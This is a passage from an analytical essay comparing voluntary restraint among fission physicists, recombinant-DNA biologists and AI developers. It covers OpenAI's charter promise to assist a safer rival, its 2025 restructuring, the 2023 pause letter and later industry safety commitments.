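After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but physicists in the neutral United States mostly continued. Szilard started with his own work, asking the *Physical Review* in February 1940 to hold a paper on a uranium-carbon reactor. Its editor, Tate (1940), confirmed that he would wait for Szilard's permission to print it. Pegram changed his mind that spring and asked Fermi to keep a measurement of carbon secret. The government's uranium committee would not impose any rules, but an admiral at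 one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

The National Academy of Sciences' research council put Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist and new Academy member, in charge of a subcommittee on uranium publications. He asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee approved harmless papers for publication and restricted the rest to a small group of researchers. He promised authors that their withheld papers would eventually be published with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. In June two Berkeley physicists published a step on the route to plutonium without realising its importance, and the protests that followed helped him win support. Within weeks his scheme covered American fission research.

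The promise about credit held. In March 1946, according to APS News (2024), Tate sent 18 voluntarily withheld letters and articles for publication.

The war did the most to change physicists' minds. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a scheme six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Szilard's appeals also contributed, because long conversations with him and the physicist Eugene Wigner had made Breit concerned about secrecy. Breit also had an official position, and his committee read papers before publication, so American authors no longer had to rely on each other's word.

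### Did the secrecy mislead Germany?

Most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Physicists in 1940 were considering graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water. The measurement that Pegram asked Fermi to withhold indicated that carbon absorbs few neutrons. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe found much higher absorption in graphite, and Germany turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020) also attributes Germany's decision to Bothe's result, which was that neutrons typically spread about 35 centimetres through graphite. The correct figure was about 50.

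Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) challenged this account in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, translating wartime German reports and recalculating the results. Bothe had measured the graphite's neutron absorption as 9.2 millibarns. Both he and Fermi had relied on an inaccurate value for how carbon scatters neutrons, and correcting it reduces Bothe's figure to 7.7 millibarns. Pure carbon accounts for only about 3.2 of this. The rest came mainly from boron, an impurity that absorbs neutrons very strongly. Bothe's graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 in the best American graphite.

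Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had detected the boron by April 1941. The German army knew about the boron when it reviewed the programme in February 1942, but judged that purer carbon was practically impossible to produce. Germany was short of coke, the raw material for graphite, while the Americans had found an exceptionally pure supply in Pennsylvania.

So Fermi's figure alone would probably not have given Germany a graphite reactor, but it might have made German physicists look harder for purer graphite in 1940. A manager at Siemens, which made Bothe's graphite, later claimed that the company could have supplied a small amount of purer graphite that year. Germany may therefore have missed an opportunity because of the secrecy, but the evidence doesn't show that the secrecy decided the outcome.

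### The experiments that biologists agreed to postpone

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. She described the plan at a summer course, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991).

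Holding back alone put Mertz at a disadvantage. In 1973 another of Berg's students, John Morrow, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer on the type of gene-cloning experiment she had given up, according to Yi's *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025). Cohen and Boyer later secured the patents on the method.

By then new enzymes had made DNA much easier to cut and join. Biologists at a conference in June 1973 asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg. Other scientists were already requesting materials for the tumour-virus experiment he had abandoned, and he recalled in TIME's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked".

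In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists worldwide to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- **Resistance and toxins.** Giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already carry, or new combinations of resistance not found in nature.
- **Animal viruses.** Joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as the small rings of DNA found in bacteria.

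The deferral was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop such molecules from spreading. The 11 signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated. Cohen and Boyer signed, so two of the scientists furthest ahead accepted the limits they were asking others to accept.

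Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, publicly promised to stop experiments of the first type he had already begun. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", but the letter did not provide for inspections, so this can only mean that no breach became known. The moratorium lasted about seven months, slightly longer than the pause an open letter asked AI developers to observe in 2023.

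### What replaced the moratorium

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. The lowest required ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench. The highest required airlocks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For riskier work, researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. Some experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

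James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the moratorium without such strict categories. On the third evening, lawyers warned the scientists about their legal liability. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to reach agreement. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson and Cohen.

The following day, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines in July 1976. It funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules, so a voluntary promise became a condition of funding. The NIH eased the restrictions substantially at the end of 1978, after experience suggested that the dangers were small.

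### Criticisms of Asilomar

Nearly everyone Berg invited was a molecular biologist. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent the meeting an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the field wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. Later critics, summarised by Yi, objected that the participants had treated risk as a technical matter and neglected wider ethical and social questions. One participant regretted that they had done little about the effect of big business on universities. Biologists had been warning about eugenic and military uses of genetic engineering since 1969.

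The public became involved anyway. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suspended some of their research while a citizens' board studied the dangers. According to TIME, the city then allowed the work under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

Other critics thought the scientists had been too cautious and that the meeting had given too little weight to evidence that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to become dangerous. Participants at a 1977 conference concluded that the strain did not pose a serious hazard. But the biologists of 1974 faced a difficulty, because some of the experiments they deferred could have shown how dangerous the work was.

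### How the cases compare

| | Fission, spring 1939 | Fission, from June 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | A few teams, though the French imagined many | American researchers; scientists in the warring countries already kept their work secret | Laboratories in more than a dozen countries |
| Commercial stakes | Hopes of industrial nuclear power | Minor compared with the war | No products yet, but growing interest |
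| Detecting a breach | Easy, but only after publication | A committee read papers before printing | Difficult until a scientist sought credit |
| End point | "Until further notice" | Eventual publication, with original dates | A review meeting early in 1975 |
| Institution to take over | None | Breit's committee | The NIH |

The biologists had more rivals than Szilard and still did better, so the number of rivals does not explain the results. The biologists also had a date for reviewing the moratorium and a funder ready to take over. A single breach would have done less damage to their effort, because one forbidden DNA experiment would not have removed the reason for other laboratories to wait. In Szilard's case, one French paper made everyone else's secrecy nearly worthless.

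AI companies differ from both groups in ways that make restraint harder. The physicists stopped publishing but kept working, and their research led to the atomic bomb, so they set a precedent for secrecy rather than for slowing down. A biologist who waited seven months could work on something else and keep a university salary, but a company that holds back a model may lose customers to a rival. Biologists also had little to gain from a secret experiment, because they needed to publish to get credit, whereas an AI developer can use a secret model to speed up its own research. The NIH could enforce its rules by withholding grants, but that would not threaten a company funded by investors and customers.

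Commercial pressure was building in biology before the moratorium ended. Stanford applied for a patent on recombinant DNA techniques in November 1974, and Boyer's efforts to commercialise them led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. Several groups then raced to clone the gene for insulin, a valuable drug. This race is a closer parallel to competition between AI companies than the moratorium is. Yi noted that during the race, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the rules that had come out of Asilomar.

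## OpenAI's promise to assist a safer rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that under certain conditions it would stop competing with a rival and help it finish first. This went further than the biologists' promise in 1974, which was only to wait. OpenAI has never publicly invoked its promise, but critics have argued that it should, and in 2025 two American states made the company adopt the charter again.

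### The clause and its gaps

OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The two sides would agree on the details case by case, but OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It also wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI.

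In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the clause amounts to a promise of low enmity, since OpenAI would not much mind a careful rival winning. If every team's enmity fell from 1 to 0.2, a leader known to be 0.2 ahead would take full precautions instead of a fifth of them. OpenAI presented the clause as a safeguard against racing. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it alongside a cap on shareholders' returns as ways to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

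The promise can only calm a race if other developers believe that OpenAI will keep it, and they cannot easily tell when it would apply. OpenAI left four matters open:

- **Who judges the rival.** OpenAI named no judge of whether a project is value-aligned and safety-conscious. By default its own leaders decide, and they have the most to lose from a yes.
- **Who measures the odds.** A rival's chance of success depends on unreleased research. The rival knows most about it, but may exaggerate to attract help or keep quiet to protect its lead.
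- **What counts as success.** "Most economically valuable work" could refer to the number of jobs, the number of tasks or the wages paid for them. OpenAI has also used a very different test. According to TechTrenches, a technology blog, its 2023 contract with Microsoft tied AGI to systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit.
- **What assisting means.** OpenAI could lend researchers, hand over computing power, share its models or merge with the rival. It did not specify a minimum, or whether it would have any say over what the rival built.

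The clause is therefore only partly a specific promise on the scale of responses to an appeal. OpenAI states what it would do and roughly when, but nobody outside the company can confirm that the time has come.

### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI briefly discussed joining a rival during a crisis over its leadership. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, 2026). Within days, Reuters reported, citing two people briefed on the matter, that the board had asked Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the companies (*OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*, 2023). He declined both. Palazzolo, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, described the merger as part of the board's effort to persuade him to take the job.

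Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member at the time of the dismissal, gave a fuller account under oath in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He said this happened on the weekend after the dismissal. The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know what these were. The talks ended almost immediately.

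The directors disagree about who wanted the merger. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about it, the others were "a lot more supportive", and Helen Toner seemed the most supportive. He did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly called part of his account false. She denied having made the call happen and disputed his recollection of the other directors' views.

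More testimony followed in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Sutskever confirmed that the board had met Anthropic about the proposal, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"* quotes Toner describing putting Amodei in charge as "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". By the time the board was considering this, OpenAI's executives were threatening to resign and Mira Murati, the head of technology, was no longer willing to serve as interim chief executive, according to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of news coverage.

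This testimony suggests that the board was urgently seeking new leadership rather than trying to honour the charter. In his account of the talks, Sutskever did not mention the clause or any finding that Anthropic was close to AGI. The board was also considering having a rival run OpenAI, which goes further than assisting that rival.

But the crisis did test the idea behind the clause, that the mission could succeed even if OpenAI did not. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. He disagreed at the time, although he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right.

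The staff and investors wanted the company to survive under Altman. He returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Before his return, Microsoft had offered to hire him and other employees. A future board that tried to honour the clause by ordering the company to stop competing would face the same problem, because it could not stop researchers from leaving to compete elsewhere.

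### The argument that OpenAI should already have stopped

In March 2026 a blogger argued that OpenAI had technically met the condition in its charter and should therefore stop competing. According to daily.dev's summary, *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*, the blogger started from the text of the clause and pointed out that Altman's predictions had moved closer, until they put AGI roughly two years away, and that OpenAI's main models ranked below those of Anthropic and Google on AI leaderboards.

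The first observation doesn't establish the odds that the clause requires, because a forecast that someone will build AGI within two years is not a forecast that a particular rival will. If there is a 60% chance that anyone succeeds in that time, and Anthropic accounts for half of it, Anthropic's own chance is 30%. Anthropic would have to account for more than five-sixths of that 60% to pass 50%. Altman may also have based his forecast mainly on OpenAI's progress, which would make it weak evidence that a rival was about to get there first.

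Leaderboards are an even rougher guide, because they compare released models on particular tests and their order changes often. *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro, from around the same time, scored highest on five independent tests of work such as programming and web research, and just behind Google's models on four others. On those figures, OpenAI was level with its rivals or slightly ahead.

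The argument also depends on a rival deserving the help. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, but it had just dropped its commitment to pause, which gave OpenAI a reason to doubt it. The two companies had also fallen out over military work. Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted military use of its AI, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, as Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Either company would find it hard to accept the other's judgement of what "value-aligned" means. And if both Anthropic and Google were ahead, OpenAI would have to choose which to help, which might only intensify the race between those two.

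Finally, OpenAI called its two-year test "typical" and left the details to an agreement with the rival. So passing the test might not automatically trigger OpenAI's help, and the rival could refuse that help, as Anthropic had in effect refused a merger.

These objections defeat the claim that OpenAI was obliged to stop in March 2026. But if OpenAI's leaders can settle every ambiguity in their own favour, no rival will ever qualify, and the promise gives nobody a reason to race less. A more modest request would have been harder to dismiss, such as the one the campaign group Not For Private Gain made in November 2025, when it asked OpenAI to disclose any information about how it would put the clause into practice. A named judge and an agreed way to estimate a rival's progress would have made the blogger's question answerable.

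### New principles without the promise

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of its principles, which did not mention stepping aside for a safer project. But OpenAI wrote that it expected to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, a news story reposted by Index.vn, therefore overstates the change when it calls it a 180-degree shift on competition. The cooperation OpenAI described is closer to the shared limits it proposed in November 2026 than to one company's withdrawal, but OpenAI did not say what would trigger it either.

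The company explained the changes in general terms but gave no specific reason for leaving out the clause. It acknowledged that it had become "a much larger force in the world" and promised to be open about when and how its principles changed. It also described AI as arriving in successive levels, each of which society has to understand and absorb. According to Desmarais, Altman had written on his blog earlier that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring.

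The 2018 clause treats AGI as a single point that one project will reach first, and asks the others to help that project reach it. If capabilities arrive gradually, there may be no clear moment to stop competing, and combining two leading developers would concentrate the power that Altman wanted to spread. This is a real objection to the clause, but it also suits a company with commercial reasons to keep competing. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* noted how strongly the new document emphasised economic benefits.

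The charter's full text, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and TechTrenches found the charter's definition of AGI still in place that September. A newer public document from OpenAI leaves the promise out, but the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring may prevent the company from dropping the charter.

### The campaign that went to the attorneys general

Until 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit controlled its commercial arm. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, the commercial arm's operating agreement put its duty to the mission and to the charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end this arrangement. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science.

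Not For Private Gain, whose organisers included a former OpenAI employee and two advocacy groups, opposed the plan in April 2025. In *An Open Letter*, it relied on OpenAI's mission but wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in those states, rather than to OpenAI. It asked them to block the conversion and keep the nonprofit in control. The signatories argued that OpenAI's founders had created a legally enforceable duty to put the public before investors, and that the attorneys general should hold the company to the plain text of its founding articles. They quoted Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying of AGI that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

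Some former OpenAI staff made a similar case. Futurism reported that one of them, Todor Markov, argued that the nonprofit's directors were legally obliged to follow the charter.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. OpenAI also said it would remove the cap on investors' profits, one of the two safeguards it had once listed together. Not For Private Gain wrote to the attorneys general again a week later, because a promise of control did not settle what the nonprofit would be able to do.

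The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 on terms that the attorneys general had negotiated. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the result with the original plan:

| Issue | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | The powers of a minority shareholder | It appoints the company's directors and can halt a model's release |
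| Attorneys general's oversight | Almost none over the company | Regular meetings, and 21 days' notice of deals that would narrow the nonprofit's rights |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | About $130 billion, or 26% |
| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI | Not mentioned | None beyond its powers over safety and directors |
| Promise to assist a safer rival | Not mentioned | The company must adopt the charter |

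The nonprofit's safety and security committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Of the terms, this one bears most directly on a race. The nonprofit's power over the company's directors is weaker than it appears, since almost the same people sit on both boards. Two-thirds of the shareholders can also vote to dismiss a director, although other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in a year.

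The attorneys general required the new company to adopt the charter as the principles it would use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called this "one of the key concessions". Not For Private Gain concluded that, by adopting the charter, OpenAI had renewed its promise to assist a safer rival. But it pointed out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

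OpenAI will therefore find it easier to ignore the promise than to delete it. The attorneys general could object if OpenAI formally abandoned the charter, but they have no obvious way to make it assist Anthropic. Their terms could help a board that was determined to keep the promise, because only the mission counts on questions of safety. If the board treated a dangerous race as a safety question, it could not cite shareholders' losses as a reason to keep competing, though it could if it treated the race as ordinary business strategy.

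### How much the power to enforce mattered

The attorneys general had leverage because OpenAI wanted to restructure without a legal fight and had to restructure before it could sell shares to the public. The blogger who quoted the same charter in March 2026 had no such leverage, and a month later OpenAI left the promise to assist a safer rival out of its new principles.

The mission still mattered a great deal in 2025 because it gave the officials their authority. They could bargain over OpenAI's structure only because OpenAI had been founded as a charity with a public purpose. An ordinary company could have made the same change without their consent. The campaign was effective because it turned a moral claim about OpenAI's purpose into a legal one and took it to the people whose job was to enforce it.

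The letter's own effect is harder to determine. OpenAI's reversal came within weeks of it, but the attorneys general were already examining the plan, and other coalitions and former employees were also pressing them. OpenAI credited civic leaders and officials but did not single out this campaign. The October terms provide stronger evidence of the officials' influence. Not For Private Gain found that the attorneys general had required most of the improvements, so OpenAI could not weaken them without risking legal action.

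Even so, the officials left OpenAI's main commercial gains largely intact. Investors' returns no longer have a cap, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now include AGI, which they used to exclude. Directors may also weigh profit against the mission in decisions such as lobbying. The nonprofit, which is responsible for caution, could earn more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so it has a financial reason to favour speed.

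OpenAI has since roughly met the terms, which gave its nonprofit a year to appoint a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. The nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. In *OpenAI Report Card*, critics complained that nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards, and judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. Critics could check whether OpenAI met this enforceable rule's deadline, but the promise to assist a rival has never had a deadline.

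Musk also tried to enforce OpenAI's mission by suing the company, but he got much less. He accused it of abandoning its nonprofit roots and asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and award $150 billion in damages to the nonprofit. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI. Musk owned a competing AI company, so OpenAI was facing a rival in court rather than a regulator whose consent it needed.

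Campaigners could not easily repeat the 2025 strategy against Anthropic, because no charity controls it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and usually only shareholders can sue such a company for neglecting its stated purpose. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters when it went public in November 2026. An independent trust appoints most of its directors, so anyone who wanted to hold Anthropic to its mission would have to start by persuading that trust.

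## The 2023 pause letter and statements signed by rival executives

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the best-known appeal to AI developers, also relied on OpenAI's own words. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published it on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. No leading developer paused. The heads of rival developers did sign a joint statement two months later and another in 2026, but neither statement required anything of their companies.

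### What the pause letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had recently written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. The institute replied, "That point is now," so the letter was partly an appeal to OpenAI's own mission.

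The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research could continue and existing products could stay on the market.

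The letter named nobody to verify the pause, and it did not explain how to tell before training whether a system would be more powerful than GPT-4. It also did not specify what would happen if the protocols were unfinished after six months.

Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed within a week, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually reached 31,810. Two signatories ran AI companies: Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, known for its image generator, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a small laboratory. Neither company was close to training a model stronger than GPT-4, so a pause would have had little effect on their work. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. Readers had more reason to heed the biologists' letter of 1974, because leaders in the field had signed it.

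Hassabis later argued that a pause would work only if the whole world took part, including China, and that nobody could monitor it. He also feared that chips would keep improving during a moratorium, so that many more people could build powerful AI when it ended. But his example was a ten-year moratorium, and chips improve far less in six months, so this objection is easier to answer than the ones about participation and monitoring.

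Commercial interest does not fully explain the refusals. The heads of Anthropic and Google declined even though a limit set at GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI first and given their companies time to catch up, much as the leader waits for the follower in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy.

### What developers did during the six months

In April 2023 Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he presented this as the company's existing plan rather than a response to the letter. Google released PaLM 2 in May and announced it was already training a successor, Gemini. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI.

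The pause would have allowed some of this, because PaLM 2 and Claude 2 were not clearly more powerful than GPT-4. Gemini, which Google was building to compete with OpenAI's best models, conflicted with it most clearly. *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023) reports that by September, companies and consumers were adopting AI even faster.

### Tegmark's account of the failure

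Albergotti interviewed Max Tegmark, the institute's president and an MIT professor, six months after the letter appeared. Tegmark said he had never expected an immediate pause. He had mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether AI development should slow down, because many feared being dismissed as Luddites.

Tegmark thought developers kept going because they could make so much money. Many of them also believed that whoever reached advanced AI first could use its power to stop everyone else. In the earlier game, this corresponds to a very high payoff from racing alone, which a letter can do little to change. He proposed government safety standards, similar to the approval drug companies need before they can sell a medicine.

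Tegmark called the letter an overwhelming success in starting a public conversation. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate, politicians who had become comfortable asking about the risks, and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

The letter asked for an immediate pause, with a government moratorium as a fallback. The fallback suggests that the institute had at least considered that developers might refuse, although it is easy to play down a goal after missing it. Tegmark's evidence of the letter's influence is weaker. Politicians would probably have taken an interest anyway, because ChatGPT had been public for less than four months when the letter appeared, and GPT-4 for about a week. He also gave no poll from before the letter to compare with the later one. The letter may well have made it easier to speak openly about slowing down, but nobody has measured how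 much.

Some people who worry about AI risk think the letter did harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called it a mistake and an overreach, and wrote that he had said so at the time. A failed public appeal can also do harm by making it common knowledge among developers that none of them is willing to stop.

### Would a pause in 2023 have been useful?

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that pausing or slowing AI in 2023 "made little sense", because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models give researchers plenty to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

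One reply is that preparation takes a long time and much of it can be done without advanced models to study. *We're Not Ready*, an essay about pausing, argues that adequate protection would require information security that could take years to build and alignment breakthroughs that nobody can schedule. Even decades might not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, also argues that many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. If he is right, starting early would have helped.

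Amodei's objection is convincing for laboratory work on alignment, since researchers cannot study deception in a model that is incapable of it. It is less convincing for security, outside inspection and law. For instance, developers could have let outside evaluators work inside their companies in 2023, and worked out the arrangements while the models were still fairly harmless. However, six months would only have been long enough to begin such work, and would have been wasted if companies had used the time to prepare larger training runs.

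### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. About 350 prominent people signed it, including Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but Meta's leaders did not.

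The statement was addressed to the world in general and asked for no specific action. A company could sign it and train a larger model the same day. Signatories risked some damage to their reputations by admitting that their own industry's product might kill everyone. Hassabis said he had thought hard before signing and would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI. He signed because he wanted credible people to oppose the view that there was no risk at all.

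He thought the statement achieved this, since anyone who dismissed the subject would now have to explain why so many leading researchers and executives took it seriously. Tegmark claimed a similar effect on debate for the pause letter. As far as is publicly known, no developer changed its training plans because of the statement.

### The bioweapons letter of June 2026

Three years later, rival executives signed a much more specific request about synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order online and which someone could use to rebuild a dangerous virus. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) asks Congress to make sellers check orders for dangerous sequences, verify that customers are legitimate and keep records that investigators could use to trace a threat. Makers of the machines that produce DNA would face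 similar duties. The signatories wanted Congress to act during its current session.

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, all signed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described them as setting aside cutthroat competition to address a threat their own technology had helped create. The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields, but called the evidence about present-day danger "genuinely mixed".

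But Gizmodo's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei Agree for Once* pointed out that the letter's main request had nothing to do with AI. The request would not require AI companies to change, test or delay any model. If anything, they stood to gain, because checking DNA orders could stop an attack that their own safeguards had missed.

Companies that sell DNA would bear the cost of a screening law, and executives from several of them signed too. Many of the largest sellers already screen orders voluntarily, either on their own or through a consortium they formed in 2009, so for them a law would mainly impose the same costs on competitors that do not screen.

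After the letter, one of its signatories wrote in The Scientist about a federal bill and a similar one in California, Assembly Bill 1864, both still proposals. The signatory warned that a regulation without audits or penalties would amount to a voluntary guideline. Legislators had started work on screening before the letter, so even a new law would not prove that the executives had persuaded them.

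### Do executives sign only when someone else pays?

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Bioweapons letter, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Make DNA screening compulsory |
| Addressee | AI laboratories, then governments | Nobody in particular | American legislators |
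| Who would pay | Leading AI developers | Nobody | DNA sellers and machine makers |
| Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | None signed | All signed | All signed |
| Direct result | No pause | No specific action | Bills still pending when The Scientist covered them |

These cases fit the hypothesis that rival executives sign together when the burden falls on someone else or on nobody. They also fit the hypothesis that executives sign when doing so would not put them behind their rivals. The extinction statement and the bioweapons letter would leave each developer's position in the race unchanged, but the pause could have put a company that obeyed it behind one that did not. An executive might accept a heavy burden that fell on every rival and still refuse the pause letter because nobody could enforce it. Hassabis raised objections of this kind, and in January 2026 he thought he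 would support a pause if every competitor joined.

A letter asking every developer to accept an equal and enforceable burden would help separate the two explanations. The July 2026 staff statement is a partial counterexample to the first explanation. Amodei also signed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the pacing tools it requested could later restrict his own company. But building the tools would not slow anyone down yet.

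Promises to governments are a harder test, because there the companies did accept burdens of their own.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect model weights, the numbers in a trained model that would let a thief run it. They also promised to reward outsiders for reporting flaws, label AI-generated content, publish their models' capabilities and limits, study risks to society and apply AI to major social problems.

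The first version of the commitments covered models more powerful than any yet released. These were nearly the same systems that the pause letter had asked companies not to train, but the companies agreed to test them rather than delay training them. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association for AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members use it to share information about risks, and it publishes technical reports, partly to help companies fulfil their voluntary commitments. The forum gave the rivals a permanent way to cooperate on safety without asking any of them to slow down.

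Companies made a more demanding promise in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. Sixteen signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and to explain what they would do if a model reached them. If they could not keep the risks below the thresholds, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

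This is a conditional pause, the closest the leading developers came to accepting the 2023 request. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) explains that the companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks.

### How well the companies kept their promises

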